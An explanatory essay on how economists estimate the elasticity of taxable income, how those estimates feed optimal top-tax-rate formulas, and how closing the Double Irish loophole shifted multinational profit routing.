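Martin Feldstein's 1995 study of the 1986 reform implied that the tax cut would pay for itself. He estimated the elasticity at between 1 and 3, but he followed fewer than 4,000 taxpayers, and his top group contained 57 tax returns. When Gerald Auten and Robert Carroll repeated his method on the Treasury's much larger set of returns, the estimate fell from about 2 to about 0.6.

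Under a progressive tax, income and the marginal rate affect each other. A person whose income falls may drop into a lower bracket, and in a naive regression this looks like a response to the rate. To avoid this problem, Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez in 2002 calculated the rate each taxpayer would have faced three years later under the new law if their income had grown at the average pace, and used only the change in that predicted rate. They pooled all the federal and state tax changes from 1979 to 1990, with about 100,000 comparisons, and estimated an elasticity of 0.4 for taxable income. For income before most deductions it was 0.12, so most of the response they measured came through deductions, exemptions and exclusions.

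Their figure became the standard one, though it depends on some seemingly arbitrary choices. Using the same kind of data in 2005, Wojciech Kopczuk got 2.3 when he included everyone, 0.36 when he left out people with incomes below $10,000, 0.82 with a cutoff of roughly $21,000, and about zero with a cutoff of $30,000. Low earners' incomes can double or halve from year to year, and in percentage terms those swings outweigh everything else. Seth Giertz applied the Gruber and Saez method to the 1990s and got 0.20, about half the figure for the 1980s.

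Kopczuk's findings give a reason to expect such differences even with perfect data. He found that people responded more strongly when they could use more deductions, and that someone with no deductions would hardly respond at all. On this view, a government partly chooses the elasticity when it writes its tax code. The history of top incomes in the United States gives this some support. In the mid-1960s, the Kennedy tax cuts lowered the average marginal rate on the top 0.01 percent of Americans from about 80 to about 65 percent. This raised the share they kept of each additional dollar by 75 percent, but their share of national income did not change. The same group responded sharply in the 1980s, when it had become worthwhile to move profits out of the corporate tax.

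In their 2012 review, Saez and colleagues put the best available estimates between 0.12 and 0.40, but warned that "there are no truly convincing estimates of the long-run elasticity". People who cite the range tend to leave out the warning. Neisser (2021) quotes both in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*. She also ran a meta-regression, which is a regression on the estimates themselves, using 1,720 estimates from 61 studies to see which features of a study go with a high or low result.

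The average estimate was 0.287 for income before deductions and 0.403 for income after them. The choice of method affected estimates for income after deductions much more. With Gruber and Saez's way of predicting the tax rate, a typical study gets 0.445 with the simplest adjustment for differences in income growth and 0.074 with Kopczuk's more elaborate one. With a newer variant that predicts the rate from older incomes, the figures are 0.887 and 0.516. More elaborate adjustments for income growth always gave lower estimates, but Neisser can't say which adjustment is right, since an elaborate one may remove part of the real response along with the noise. Estimates for income after deductions were also higher where the top 1 percent had a larger share of income, which may mean that even the careful studies' estimates still include some rising inequality that isn't a response to tax.

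Neisser then looked for signs that researchers publish the results they expect. The estimates cluster just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and dip just below it, and the cluster is sharper in journals than in working papers. There are fewer negative estimates than chance would produce, unusually many between 0.7 and 1, and few above 1, a level that many economists regard as extreme. For income before deductions, the missing estimates make the published average too high. For income after deductions, Neisser thinks the bias runs mostly downward, with results from 0 to 0.4 more likely to be published than results from 0.4 to 0.8. The evidence for this downward bias is weaker because her simplest test found no clear relation between the size of the estimates and their margins of error. A relation appeared only when she accounted for the journal's prestige.

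The more trustworthy studies come from places that allow better comparisons. Stantcheva singles out Kleven and Schultz's study of Denmark, where inequality was stable and they could use the whole population's tax returns. A 1987 reform raised marginal rates on labour income for some Danes and cut them for others. The two groups' incomes had moved in parallel for years, then separated in the first year of the new rates. Across all the reforms they studied, Kleven and Schultz estimated an elasticity of about 0.1 for labour income and 0.2 to 0.3 for capital income. Danish taxpayers have few ways to avoid tax, so these estimates are a poor guide to countries where avoidance is easier.

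### Counting the pile at a threshold

Estimating the response from bunching requires no tax reform or comparison group. For example, a tax rate might rise from 20 percent to 40 percent on income above $50,000. Someone who would earn $50,800 under a flat 20 percent tax is willing to earn the last $800 if they keep 80 cents of each dollar, but not if they keep 60, so they cut back. They stop at $50,000 because they still keep 80 cents of each dollar below that. Everyone else who would have earned slightly more than $50,000 does the same, so incomes bunch at the threshold. Someone who would have earned $90,000 also cuts back, but still earns well above the threshold.

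Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, made this into a measuring method, which he published in final form in 2010. The more people respond, the further up the income scale the pile draws from, so its size is proportional to the elasticity. The economist draws a smooth curve through the number of taxpayers at incomes some way from the threshold, extends it across the gap, and counts how many people stand above the curve. Say that there would be 1,000 taxpayers in every $1,000 band of income and that the pile holds 1,460 extra people. They must have come from the $1,460 just above the threshold, so the last person to join the pile would otherwise have earned $51,460. Then

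e = log(51,460 / 50,000) / log(0.80 / 0.60) ≈ 0.1

Saez applied this method to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low earners, mainly those with children. The credit grows with each dollar earned until it reaches its maximum at a first threshold, stays level for a while, and then shrinks. He found a clear pile of taxpayers at the first threshold, which implied an elasticity of about 0.25, but the pile appeared only among the self-employed. Employers report wages to the tax authority, while the self-employed report their own income and, if they are below the threshold, can get a bigger credit by claiming to have earned more than they did. Later work with audit data found that false reporting accounts for most of the pile.

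He also found some bunching where income tax first becomes due, especially in the 1960s, when the schedule was simple and seldom changed. He found none at the other income tax thresholds, even where the rate rose sharply. An earlier study of his had suggested that people do respond to those thresholds. Around 1980, the thresholds were fixed in dollars, so inflation of about 10 percent a year pushed people into higher brackets. Taxpayers about to cross a threshold seemed to report less income than similar people who weren't, with an elasticity of around 0.3, although the margin of error was wide. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because people who avoided crossing a threshold from one year to the next would be unlikely to ignore it the rest of the time.

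The econometricians Sören Blomquist, Whitney Newey and their co-authors raised a more basic objection in 2021. The method requires an estimate of how many people would have been just above the threshold without the kink, but the kink has moved those people. If there would have been 500 taxpayers in each $1,000 band above the threshold instead of 1,000, the same 1,460 people at the threshold must have come from the $2,920 above it, and the elasticity is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Data from a single tax schedule cannot show which elasticity is right, so the estimate depends on the smooth curve that researchers assume.

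A distribution is unlikely to thin out by half exactly at a government threshold by coincidence. A pile that moves when the threshold moves, as the window counts did when Parliament lowered the exemption, is also good evidence that people are responding. But this evidence doesn't show how strongly they respond, which is what the method is meant to measure. *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets* (Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026) suggests other sources for the missing curve: an experiment, other states with different tax laws, firms that face different kinks, or people whose age exempts them from the kink.

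Dutz and colleagues also address Saez's assumption that everyone has the same elasticity. If people differ, the pile mixes strong responders from far above the threshold with weak ones from close to it, and no single person marks its edge. They therefore calculate the highest and lowest average elasticities that fit the data. Among self-employed Norwegians at the top tax bracket between 2006 and 2018, a test rejected the assumption that everyone responds alike, but the average could be at most 0.073 if a change in wealth alone does not affect how much people earn, and at most 0.161 if it does. These are low figures for the group with the most control over what it reports. The curve showing how incomes would be distributed without the kink was still extrapolated from incomes at least 30,000 kroner away from the threshold. The results barely changed when the researchers relied on less of the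 curve's upper end, but they still had to extrapolate the stretch nearest the kink, where Blomquist and Newey's objection applies.

Notches give economists more evidence because they leave a gap in reported incomes just above the threshold as well as a cluster at or just below it. Suppose a tax takes 5 percent of a person's whole income up to 300,000 rupees, and 7.5 percent of the whole income if it is higher. Someone who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, while someone who earns 305,000 keeps about 282,000. Nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust their income would choose to report between 300,000 and about 308,000 rupees, whatever their elasticity. People who still report incomes in that range either have not noticed the notch or could not adjust.

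In a 2013 study of Pakistan, whose income tax had a series of notches, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found large, sharp piles of taxpayers just below the thresholds, as in the window tax records. Yet most taxpayers in the ranges just above the thresholds stayed there, even though earning slightly less would have left them with more after tax. Kleven and Waseem used the size of this group to estimate that the piles would be much larger if everyone could adjust. Their estimate of the underlying elasticity was still modest, because a notch offers such a large reward for a small move that even people who care little about the tax rate will make it.

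### What it costs to respond

An ordinary kink leaves no hole in the earnings distribution to measure, and friction can hide a response completely. Someone earning $50,000 with a true elasticity of 0.25 would ideally earn about $625 less if the amount they kept of each additional dollar fell from 60 cents to 57. That adjustment would be worth only about $9, because the loss avoided ranges from 3 cents on the last dollar to almost nothing on the first of the $625. If the amount they kept fell to 42 cents instead, they would ideally earn about $3,750 less, and adjusting would be worth nearly $340. A tax change six times as large makes adjusting 36 times as valuable. If learning about the rule and rearranging one's work costs $50, everyone in this position will ignore the smaller change and respond to the larger one, so an economist who studied only the smaller change would conclude that the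 elasticity was zero.

Danish data show this pattern. Saez and colleagues cite a study by Raj Chetty and others in which large kinks produced disproportionately more bunching than small ones. Kleven and Schultz found the same pattern when they followed people through the 1987 reform. The elasticity was 0.26 for those who received large tax cuts and 0.19 for those who received small ones. This creates a trade-off for researchers, because the cleanest comparisons come from quirks in the tax code that treat similar people differently, and taxpayers are least likely to know about those quirks.

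How much people know also depends on where they live. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts*, mapped bunching at the first threshold of the Earned Income Tax Credit, using tax records for more than 75 million people from 1996 to 2009. In 2008, 6.5 percent of people claiming the credit in Chicago were self-employed and reported exactly the income that gave the largest refund, compared with 0.6 percent in Rapid City, South Dakota, under the same rules. Across the country this bunching nearly tripled between 1996 and 2009 as it spread between areas.

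The records of people who moved suggest that bunching in Chicago reflects knowledge of where the threshold is, rather than a greater willingness to cheat. People who moved from an area with little bunching to one with a lot began to report incomes closer to the amount that gives the largest refund. Those who moved the other way kept their larger refunds. The effect of a local culture of cheating or lax local enforcement should fade when a person leaves, whereas people remember where the threshold is. Bunching was also more common where many people claimed the credit, where professional tax preparers were available, and where people searched Google more often for phrases containing the word "tax". Differences in tax compliance between areas explained little of the variation in bunching.

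Chetty and colleagues then used the areas with little bunching to estimate what people would earn without the credit, and looked for a response among wage earners, for whom Saez had found no bunching. Few employees can set their earnings to the dollar, so any response would be spread over a range of incomes instead of forming a spike. They compared people before and after the birth of a first child, which makes a family eligible for a much larger credit. Wage earners in well-informed and poorly informed areas had similar earnings up to the birth. Afterwards, earnings in the well-informed areas became more concentrated around the range where the credit is largest. A third child, which did not change the credit in those years, produced no such difference.

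Most of this response was low earners earning more, and it was probably real work, because employers had reported the wages. In the paper's headline estimates, the elasticity in the range where the credit grows was 0.21 nationally and 0.58 in the tenth of neighbourhoods that knew the schedule best. Both figures are well above the zero that wage earners' bunching implied. The estimates assume that people in the least informed areas knew nothing about how the credit changes with income, so the true response is larger if they knew a little.

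A measured elasticity partly reflects how hard it was to respond at the time. In the example above, nobody would adjust to the smaller tax change at a cost of $50. If a tax preparer or a computer program cut the cost to $5, everybody would, and the measured elasticity would rise from zero to 0.25, though neither the tax nor people's preferences had changed. An analyst studying the self-employed in Rapid City in 2008 would have found almost no bunching at the credit's first threshold and could reasonably have advised Congress not to worry about it. That advice would have been wrong for Chicago the same year, and for Rapid City as soon as enough people there learned what people in Chicago knew.

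## How much does an optimized tax rate lose when the assumed response is wrong?

A government that calculates its top tax rate has to assume one elasticity, even though the estimates are uncertain. James Mirrlees gave the problem its modern form in 1971. In his model, a government wants to redistribute money from high earners to low earners, because an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. But it can only tax what people earn, and higher taxes give them less reason to earn. Saez showed in 2001 that the best rate for the highest incomes depends on a few quantities that economists can estimate. His formula is now a benchmark for tax schedules designed by AI.

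### The top-rate formula

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, apply the formula to the United States. In 2007 the top 1 percent of tax filers had incomes above about $400,000, and their average income was about $1.2 million. If the government raised the marginal rate on income above $400,000 by one percentage point and nobody reacted, the average top filer would pay $8,000 more, which is 1 percent of the $800,000 they earn above the threshold.

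People react to a higher rate, and the revenue lost depends on how high the rate already is. At 50 percent, one more point cuts what they keep of an extra dollar from 50 cents to 49, a fall of 2 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, their reported income falls by 0.5 percent, or $6,000. The government loses $3,000 in tax on that income but still comes out $5,000 ahead. At 72.7 percent, one more point cuts what they keep by about 3.7 percent and their reported income by $11,000. The lost tax on that income is $8,000, which cancels the $8,000 raised by the extra point, and any further increase loses money.

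In symbols, z is the average income in the top bracket, z* is the threshold and τ is the rate. A small increase Δτ gains (z − z*)Δτ and loses τ · e · z · Δτ / (1 − τ). Revenue peaks where the two are equal. Writing a for z / (z − z*), this gives

τ* = 1 / (1 + a·e)

With the American figures, a is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, and with e = 0.25 the formula gives 73 percent. A smaller a means more income lies above the threshold, where the higher rate applies. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) puts a at about 2 in continental Europe and Japan, where top incomes are less concentrated, which lowers the answer to 67 percent. Economists can calculate a from tax returns, and in the United States it barely changes wherever they put the threshold above $300,000. Nearly all the uncertainty is about e. With a at 1.5, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 57 percent, and 1 gives 40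 percent.

The 73 percent rate covers every tax on an extra dollar of earnings, including state income tax, Medicare and sales tax. The comparable American rate in 2011 was about 42.5 percent.

The rate that raises the most revenue is optimal only if the planner gives no weight to the money top earners lose. Diamond and Saez defend zero weight as a close approximation. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's consumption, a dollar is worth only 3.9 percent as much to someone with the top group's average income as to the median family. Counting that value lowers the optimal rate by about one percentage point. A planner who cares more about top earners will choose a lower rate, but no planner has a good reason to go above the revenue-maximizing rate, because a tax cut from there would leave both the taxpayers and the government with more money.

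### A planner with the wrong elasticity

The following country is invented. It taxes all income at a flat 40 percent, people report $100 billion, and the government collects $40 billion. Under a flat tax the threshold is zero, so a is 1 and revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + e). If people respond with a constant elasticity, revenue at any rate r is proportional to r(1 − r)^e. In billions of dollars it is

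100 × r × ((1 − r) / 0.6)^e

A planner who believes e is 0.25 sets the rate at 80 percent and expects to collect $60.8 billion. The table shows the revenue under three assumed and three true elasticities, and the loss relative to the best rate for each true elasticity.

| Planner's belief and rate | True e = 0.25 | True e = 0.5 | True e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.25, rate 80% | $60.8bn (best) | $46.2bn (−7%) | $26.7bn (−36%) |
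| e = 0.5, rate 67% | $57.6bn (−5%) | $49.7bn (best) | $37.0bn (−11%) |
| e = 1, rate 50% | $47.8bn (−21%) | $45.6bn (−8%) | $41.7bn (best) |

Getting the elasticity wrong by a factor of two costs only 5 to 11 percent of revenue, because revenue changes slowly near its peak. As in the window-tax town, the shortfall against the forecast is much larger than the revenue lost. If the true elasticity is 0.5, the planner who set an 80 percent rate collects 24 percent less than expected, but only 7 percent less than the best flat rate would have raised.

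Misjudging the elasticity by a factor of four loses a lot of revenue, and the loss is larger when the planner underestimates the response. If the true elasticity is 1, the 80 percent rate raises $26.7 billion, a third less than the government collected before the reform. Leaving the rate at 40 percent would have lost only 4 percent of the maximum revenue. A planner who overestimates the response and sets a 50 percent rate when 80 would have been best loses 21 percent of the maximum, but still collects more than before the reform.

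The difference is larger if we also count what taxpayers keep. The planner who sets the rate too low gives up $13 billion in revenue, but taxpayers keep $47.8 billion instead of $15.2 billion. The planner who sets it too high collects $15 billion less than the best rate would, and taxpayers keep $6.7 billion of reported income instead of $41.7 billion. Some taxpayers will have more free time or undeclared income to make up for it, but much of the loss benefits nobody.

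If the planner cannot tell which of the three elasticities is right, 67 percent is a sensible choice. It is the best rate under only one of them, but it loses at most 11 percent under the other two.

Planners may also underestimate the response to a large reform because most estimates come from fairly small tax changes, which people often ignore. Raising the rate from 40 to 80 percent would cut the share people keep by two-thirds. Almost everyone would then find it worth paying for advice, so the elasticity that fitted the old data would probably be too low.

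### The elasticity as a policy choice

Part of e reflects preferences that stay the same under any tax code, such as wanting Fridays off more than extra money. The rest depends on what the law exempts, how well the tax authority checks, and how cheaply an accountant can turn one kind of income into another. A government has some control over all three, but the planner in the example treats e as if it were entirely a fact about people.

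*The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Slemrod and Kopczuk, 2002) models a government that chooses the breadth of the tax base as well as the rate. Broadening the base lowers the elasticity, but some kinds of income are expensive to tax, so there is an optimal elasticity as well as an optimal rate. The optimal tax may be less progressive if a narrow base is held fixed, but more progressive if the government can also broaden it.

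Diamond and Saez show how much the optimal top tax rate could depend on the assumed response. For high earners, Gruber and Saez estimated an elasticity of 0.57 for taxable income and 0.17 for income before deductions. The first estimate gives an optimal top rate of 54 percent, and the second gives 80 percent. The 80 percent rate probably overstates what a government could achieve, because people who lose their deductions will look for other ways to lower their tax.

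Suppose the true elasticity in the invented country is 0.5 and the planner has set the rate at 80 percent. If the planner learned the true elasticity and cut the rate to 67 percent, revenue would rise from $46.2 billion to $49.7 billion. If the planner instead kept the rate at 80 percent and closed enough avoidance routes to lower the elasticity to 0.25, revenue would rise to $60.8 billion. Enforcement would cost some of that gain, though income that people had been sheltering at the old 40 percent rate would also return to the tax base.

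In their review, Saez and colleagues use a small model to show why a loophole is wasteful even apart from the lost revenue. When the law taxes all income alike, nobody pays to disguise it. If the law exempts one form of income, people will spend up to the tax saving to move their income into that form, and that spending produces nothing. A small tax on the exempt form reduces this waste. Governments still have reasons to exempt some income, such as avoiding the cost of collecting tax on it, encouraging gifts to charity, or sparing people with large medical bills.

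Kopczuk cites evidence from other taxes, including property tax in the Democratic Republic of Congo and tariffs in India, that enforcement changes how strongly people respond to rates. An elasticity estimated under weak enforcement therefore poorly predicts how people will respond after the government hires more inspectors.

### Waste and transfers

Feldstein argued in 1999 that the taxable income elasticity also measures a tax's excess burden, the loss beyond the revenue it raises. At a 40 percent rate, the last dollar that people remove from their tax returns costs them 40 cents, whether they shelter it or work less, so the economist need not know which they did. Using this reasoning, Saez and colleagues calculate that raising one more dollar from the top bracket costs its taxpayers $1.76 if the elasticity is 0.5, the top rate is 35 percent and a = 1.6.

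Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, points out that the taxpayer's cost may be someone else's gain. If hiding another dollar carries an expected fine of 40 cents, the taxpayer bears that cost, but the government receives the money and the economy loses nothing. This assumes that the taxpayer does not mind risk, since worry about a possible audit would be a real loss. Private transfers have the same effect. An executive who takes untaxed perks instead of salary, such as a better office building, has to share some of the benefit with colleagues.

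Chetty therefore replaces Feldstein's measure with a weighted average. If μ is the share of the sheltering cost that uses up real resources, the loss from a small rise in the tax rate t is

t × [μ × (fall in reported income) + (1 − μ) × (fall in earned income)]

Suppose a slightly higher tax rate cuts reported income by $100 because people earn $20 less and shelter the other $80. At a 40 percent rate, Feldstein's method gives an efficiency loss of $40. If only a tenth of the cost of sheltering is waste, Chetty's formula gives a loss of $11.20, with $8 from the lost earnings and $3.20 from the sheltering.

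The share μ is hard to measure, so Chetty used rough proxies for a few ways of reducing taxable income. Businesses pay 2 to 4 percent to accept credit cards, which suggests what they give up by dealing in cash to hide sales. Seven offshore banks charged about 0.2 percent on average to set up and run a $1 million account, and six law firms charged about 2 percent to set up a $1 million trust. These figures are far below 40 percent, but they leave out risk and some legal fees, and the next dollar may be more expensive to hide than the average one. By contrast, someone who buys a bigger house than they want to get a larger deduction wastes close to the full 40 cents. Chetty also cites a study of Russia's 2001 tax reform. Reported incomes changed a great deal after the reform but consumption hardly changed, so little of what people had spent on hiding income can have been real waste.

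The 2009 published version adds that some people overestimate the cost of evasion and avoidance, which also breaks the link between the tax rate and the waste.

The planner who set an 80 percent rate still loses the revenue whether people stopped working or hid their income, except for any part that comes back through fines and other taxes. Chetty says explicitly that a government still needs the taxable income elasticity to predict revenue and choose its rates.

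### Three elasticities

Piketty and colleagues divide the elasticity into three parts. The real elasticity covers changes in work and other productive activity, and the avoidance elasticity covers changes in the form or timing of income. The bargaining elasticity covers the effort that people put into getting a larger share of what others produce. An executive who persuades the board to pay another $1 million without doing anything more for the company gains at the expense of shareholders, other employees or customers. A high tax rate makes such persuasion less rewarding, and when the executive's pay falls, the money goes to someone else. With t as the tax rate on sheltered income, the formula becomes

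τ* = (1 + t·a·e₂ + a·e₃) / (1 + a·(e₁ + e₂ + e₃))

where e₁ is the real elasticity, e₂ avoidance and e₃ bargaining. It assumes that top earners start out with pay equal to what they produce. With a = 1.5, and sheltered income taxed at 20 percent, the optimal top rates are:

| Explanation of the response | Real | Avoidance | Bargaining | Optimal top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real activity | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
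| Mostly avoidance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 62% |
| Mostly avoidance, after the government closes most routes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 71% |
| Mostly bargaining | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 83% |

The total elasticity is 0.5 in every row except the third, so an economist who measured it perfectly would still need to know how people were responding to choose among rates from 57 to 83 percent. The optimal rate is higher in the avoidance case than in the real-response case because the government still collects 20 cents on each sheltered dollar. Saez and colleagues find a similar effect when income moves between tax bases. If half the income that leaves personal returns reappears where the government taxes it at 30 percent, their optimal rate rises from 55.6 to 62.2 percent.

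The middle rows also show why Piketty and colleagues want governments to close avoidance routes before raising rates. A government that raises its rate to 71 percent with the routes still open goes above the rate that brings in the most revenue. If it could tax every form of income alike, avoidance would stop mattering, and the real elasticity of 0.2 would allow a rate of 77 percent. Governments can't close every route, because cash businesses and offshore accounts are hard to police and lobbyists defend many exemptions.

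The evidence for the 83 percent figure is weaker. Among 18 rich countries since the 1970s, those that cut top tax rates most saw the largest increases in the top 1 percent's share of income but did not grow noticeably faster. That is what one would expect if the rich had mostly gained at other people's expense. But growth differs between countries for many other reasons, and a government that expects slow growth may cut taxes because of it, which would hide any benefit of the cuts. Piketty and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The 2014 published version adds that American chief executives were more likely to receive extra pay for good luck when top tax rates were low.

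### The case for lower top rates

Economists can accept the formula and still want much lower rates. Gruber and Saez estimated that high earners' taxable income responded most strongly, and concluded that, for most views about redistribution, marginal rates should be lower at high incomes than at low ones. Diamond and Saez answer that a government should remove the opportunities for avoidance that make taxable income respond so much. That is good advice for a legislature that can change both the tax base and the rate, but a planner who controls only the rate should, on the estimates above, choose one closer to 54 percent than to 80.

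Many people also reject the assumption that a top earner's loss hardly counts. If a dollar in a top earner's hands is worth half as much as a dollar of public revenue, the optimal rate falls from 73 percent to 57 percent. The American rate of 42.5 percent would be optimal if the top earner's dollar were worth 72 cents of public revenue, or if it were worth nothing and the elasticity were 0.9. Better data could rule out an elasticity of 0.9, but it could not settle whether people are entitled to most of what they earn.

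Other people bear part of a tax on the rich. If surgeons respond by working less, hospitals need fewer nurses, and nurses' pay may fall. *Tax Incidence and Implications* extends Saez's 2001 model to include this effect and finds that it lowers the optimal top rate. Saez and colleagues reply that in a standard competitive model such effects only transfer money between groups of workers, and the government can reverse them by adjusting the taxes on each group. An income tax cannot easily do that, because it taxes a nurse and a plumber with the same income the same amount.

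The bargaining argument can also imply a lower optimal rate. Piketty and colleagues work through a case, loosely based on Japan, in which top earners receive only half of what they produce. The usual formula gives 67 percent, but the optimal rate is 33 percent, because half of every extra dollar these people produce already goes to someone else. Much the same reasoning applies to an inventor whose work raises other people's wages.

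An older theoretical result put the marginal rate on the very highest earner at zero. Nobody earns more than that person, so a higher rate on their last dollar raises no revenue from anyone else and only discourages them from earning it. Diamond and Saez show that this result applies to almost nobody except that one person. Even among the 400 Americans with the highest incomes in 2007, the Pareto parameter a was 1.67, which with an elasticity of 0.25 gives a marginal rate of about 71 percent.

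The strongest reason for caution about 73 percent is that the elasticity behind it comes from studies covering only a few years. Diamond and Saez acknowledge that high rates might discourage people from training for demanding careers, and that there is little good evidence on whether they do. If the elasticity were 0.25 over three years but 0.5 over a generation, the revenue-maximizing top rate would be 57 percent. A government that had set the rate at 73 percent would not see the error in its early receipts.

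## What happens when lawmakers close a loophole?

In the invented country, closing avoidance routes raised more money than finding a better rate. Real governments find it hard to raise money this way, because companies that paid advisers to find one route can pay them to find another. The best-documented example is the Double Irish, which American multinationals, mainly in software and pharmaceuticals, used from the late 1980s until about 2020 to pay very little tax on profits from sales abroad.

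### Two Irish companies and a Dutch one

The arrangement exploited two definitions of where a company resides for tax. The United States uses the place of incorporation, while Ireland used the place where directors managed the company. The United States therefore treated a company incorporated in Dublin and managed from Bermuda as Irish, and Ireland treated it as resident in Bermuda, which has traditionally had no corporate income tax.

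Samarakoon (2023), in *The Effect of the Closure of the Double Irish Arrangement*, a study of confidential US tax returns, describes how the arrangement works. The American parent agrees to share the cost of developing a program with an Irish company, which in return gets the rights to it outside the United States. Tax authorities struggle to determine a fair price for such rights. The Irish company then licenses the program to a second Irish company, managed in Ireland, which sells it across Europe and the Middle East.

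Suppose the second company takes in $100, spends $10 on staff and offices, and pays the first company a royalty of $85. It has $5 of profit left and owes Ireland 63 cents at the 12.5 percent rate. The first company owes nothing on the $85. If the parent had earned the whole $90 at home, it would have owed up to $31.50 at the old US rate of 35 percent.

American law guarded against this by immediately taxing certain income that foreign subsidiaries make by dealing with each other. But in 1997 the Treasury adopted the "check-the-box" rule, which lets a company choose on a form whether US tax law treats a foreign subsidiary as a separate corporation or as part of its owner. Parent companies chose to treat the second Irish company as part of the first, so the royalty between them no longer existed for US tax purposes. The number of Irish entities with this status in Samarakoon's data rose from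 159 to 1,991 during that tax year. Until 2018 the United States taxed most other foreign profits only when companies brought them home, so companies left them abroad.

Ireland could withhold tax on a royalty paid directly to Bermuda. Royalties could pass between European Union countries without this tax, and the Netherlands did not tax them on the way out, so groups put a Dutch company between the two Irish ones. This gave the arrangement its full name, the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich. Ireland relaxed its withholding rules in 2010, and many groups no longer needed the Dutch company. A computer program has since rediscovered the Dutch route.

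Royalty treaties keep two countries from taxing the same payment, and the check-the-box rule was meant to end disputes about how to classify businesses. The designers of these rules did not anticipate that companies could combine them. Samarakoon identified 134 American groups that probably used the combination and estimates that they routed $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion of profit through it between 1998 and 2018.

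### The closure and the next-cheapest route

In October 2014 the Irish finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced that companies incorporated in Ireland would be tax resident there. The change applied to new companies from 1 January 2015, and existing ones had until the end of 2020 to adjust, according to Heather Self of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Samarakoon treats 2020 as the first year of full closure. If some groups could still use the loophole that year, the 2020 returns understate the eventual response.

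Samarakoon compared the 134 users with 268 American multinationals that had similar revenue, assets, foreign profits and numbers of subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Until 2019, the royalties that users reported in the United States did not rise relative to the other companies'. In 2020 they jumped by $59 billion. The users waited until the last moment for the same reason that high earners hurried to take income before a tax rise, which was to use the low rate for as long as it lasted.

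The $59 billion is only 31 to 38 percent of the profit that went through the arrangement in 2018, and a few very large companies account for most of it. When Samarakoon used logarithms, which give those companies less weight, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The rates explain why many groups did not move. The US tax reform of 2017 cut the corporate rate to 21 percent, set a minimum tax of 10.5 percent on many foreign profits, and offered 13.125 percent on income from foreign customers if the company held the underlying ideas in the United States. Samarakoon's simplified calculation, for a group with a single foreign subsidiary, compares the choices:

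| Period | Keep the profit in the Irish structure | Move it to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | about 2% | 35% |
| 2018–19 | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| 2020, at the ordinary Irish rate | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| 2020, at the Irish rate for patents and software | 11.75% | 13.1% |

Ireland had prepared the alternatives. The last row reflects a special 6.25 percent rate that it introduced in 2016. It also let companies that bought intellectual property deduct the price from the income the property earned, at first up to 80 percent of that income a year. A parliamentary answer in the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament, records that the government raised this cap to 100 percent from 1 January 2015, the day the Double Irish closed to newcomers. According to the answer, the old cap only spread the deductions over more years, and the change brought Ireland into line with other countries. Still,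 a subsidiary that bought rights earning $1 billion a year would have owed at least $25 million annually under the old cap, and could owe nothing under the new one until it had deducted the full purchase price. Ireland restored the 80 percent cap for new purchases in late 2017.

Boller, Luo and Sun (2024), in *The End of the Double Irish*, found that companies took up the offers of both Ireland and the United States. Royalties from Ireland to the United States grew from almost nothing to more than €114 billion in 2024. Irish corporate tax receipts also surged, and by 2023 they were about 6 percent of the American total, though Ireland has less than 2 percent of the American population. American multinationals with Irish subsidiaries reported a growing share of their income in the United States but paid a shrinking share of their tax there. Google moved its rights from Bermuda to the United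 States, and TaxWatch, in *The hangover after the double Irish* (2020), expected little extra tax for any other country.

Like the taxpayers in Kopczuk's account, a multinational looks for the cheapest route, counting tax, advice and reorganization. When a government closes that route, the group moves to the second-cheapest, which may still cost much less than ordinary taxation. For example, $1 billion of profit might cost 1 percent through Bermuda, 6 percent in Ireland, 13 percent in the United States or 25 percent in the customers' own countries. Closing the Bermuda route would raise the group's cost by $50 million, most of which might go to Ireland, and a German official who expected to collect $250 million would get nothing.

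### How much profit moves, and who is counting

If companies only switched routes, total profit shifting should barely have fallen. Measuring that shifting means estimating what companies would have reported without havens. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) did this in *The Missing Profits of Nations* by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens reported 30 to 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported about $8. They treated nearly all of the excess as shifted and estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits these companies made outside their home countries.

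*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, provides the latest figures in the series. It estimates that companies shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34 percent of their foreign profits. The share has fallen slightly, whereas the earlier trend would have taken it above 40 percent. American companies account for all of the decline since 2018. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 percent in 2023, while the share for other countries' companies rose from 27 to 31 percent. The 2017 reform and the Irish closure probably both contributed to the decline.

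Forstater's *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations* (2018) warned that people may mistake such percentages for money that governments could collect. The 34 percent applies to foreign profits, which are less than a fifth of all corporate profits. Gidron and colleagues estimated the lost revenue at 7.6 percent of corporate tax receipts.

Other researchers dispute the size of the problem. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, examined the US government survey behind several well-known estimates. If an American parent owns a Dutch holding company, which owns a German subsidiary that earns $10 million, the survey records that income twice, once for the subsidiary and again as the holding company's investment income. Half of the $20 million total then appears to be in a haven. By 2016 these duplicate entries made up 67 percent of the recorded net income of foreign affiliates.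 When Blouin and Robinson removed them from a study by the economist Kimberly Clausing, its estimate of US revenue lost in 2012 fell from $77–111 billion to about $10 billion.

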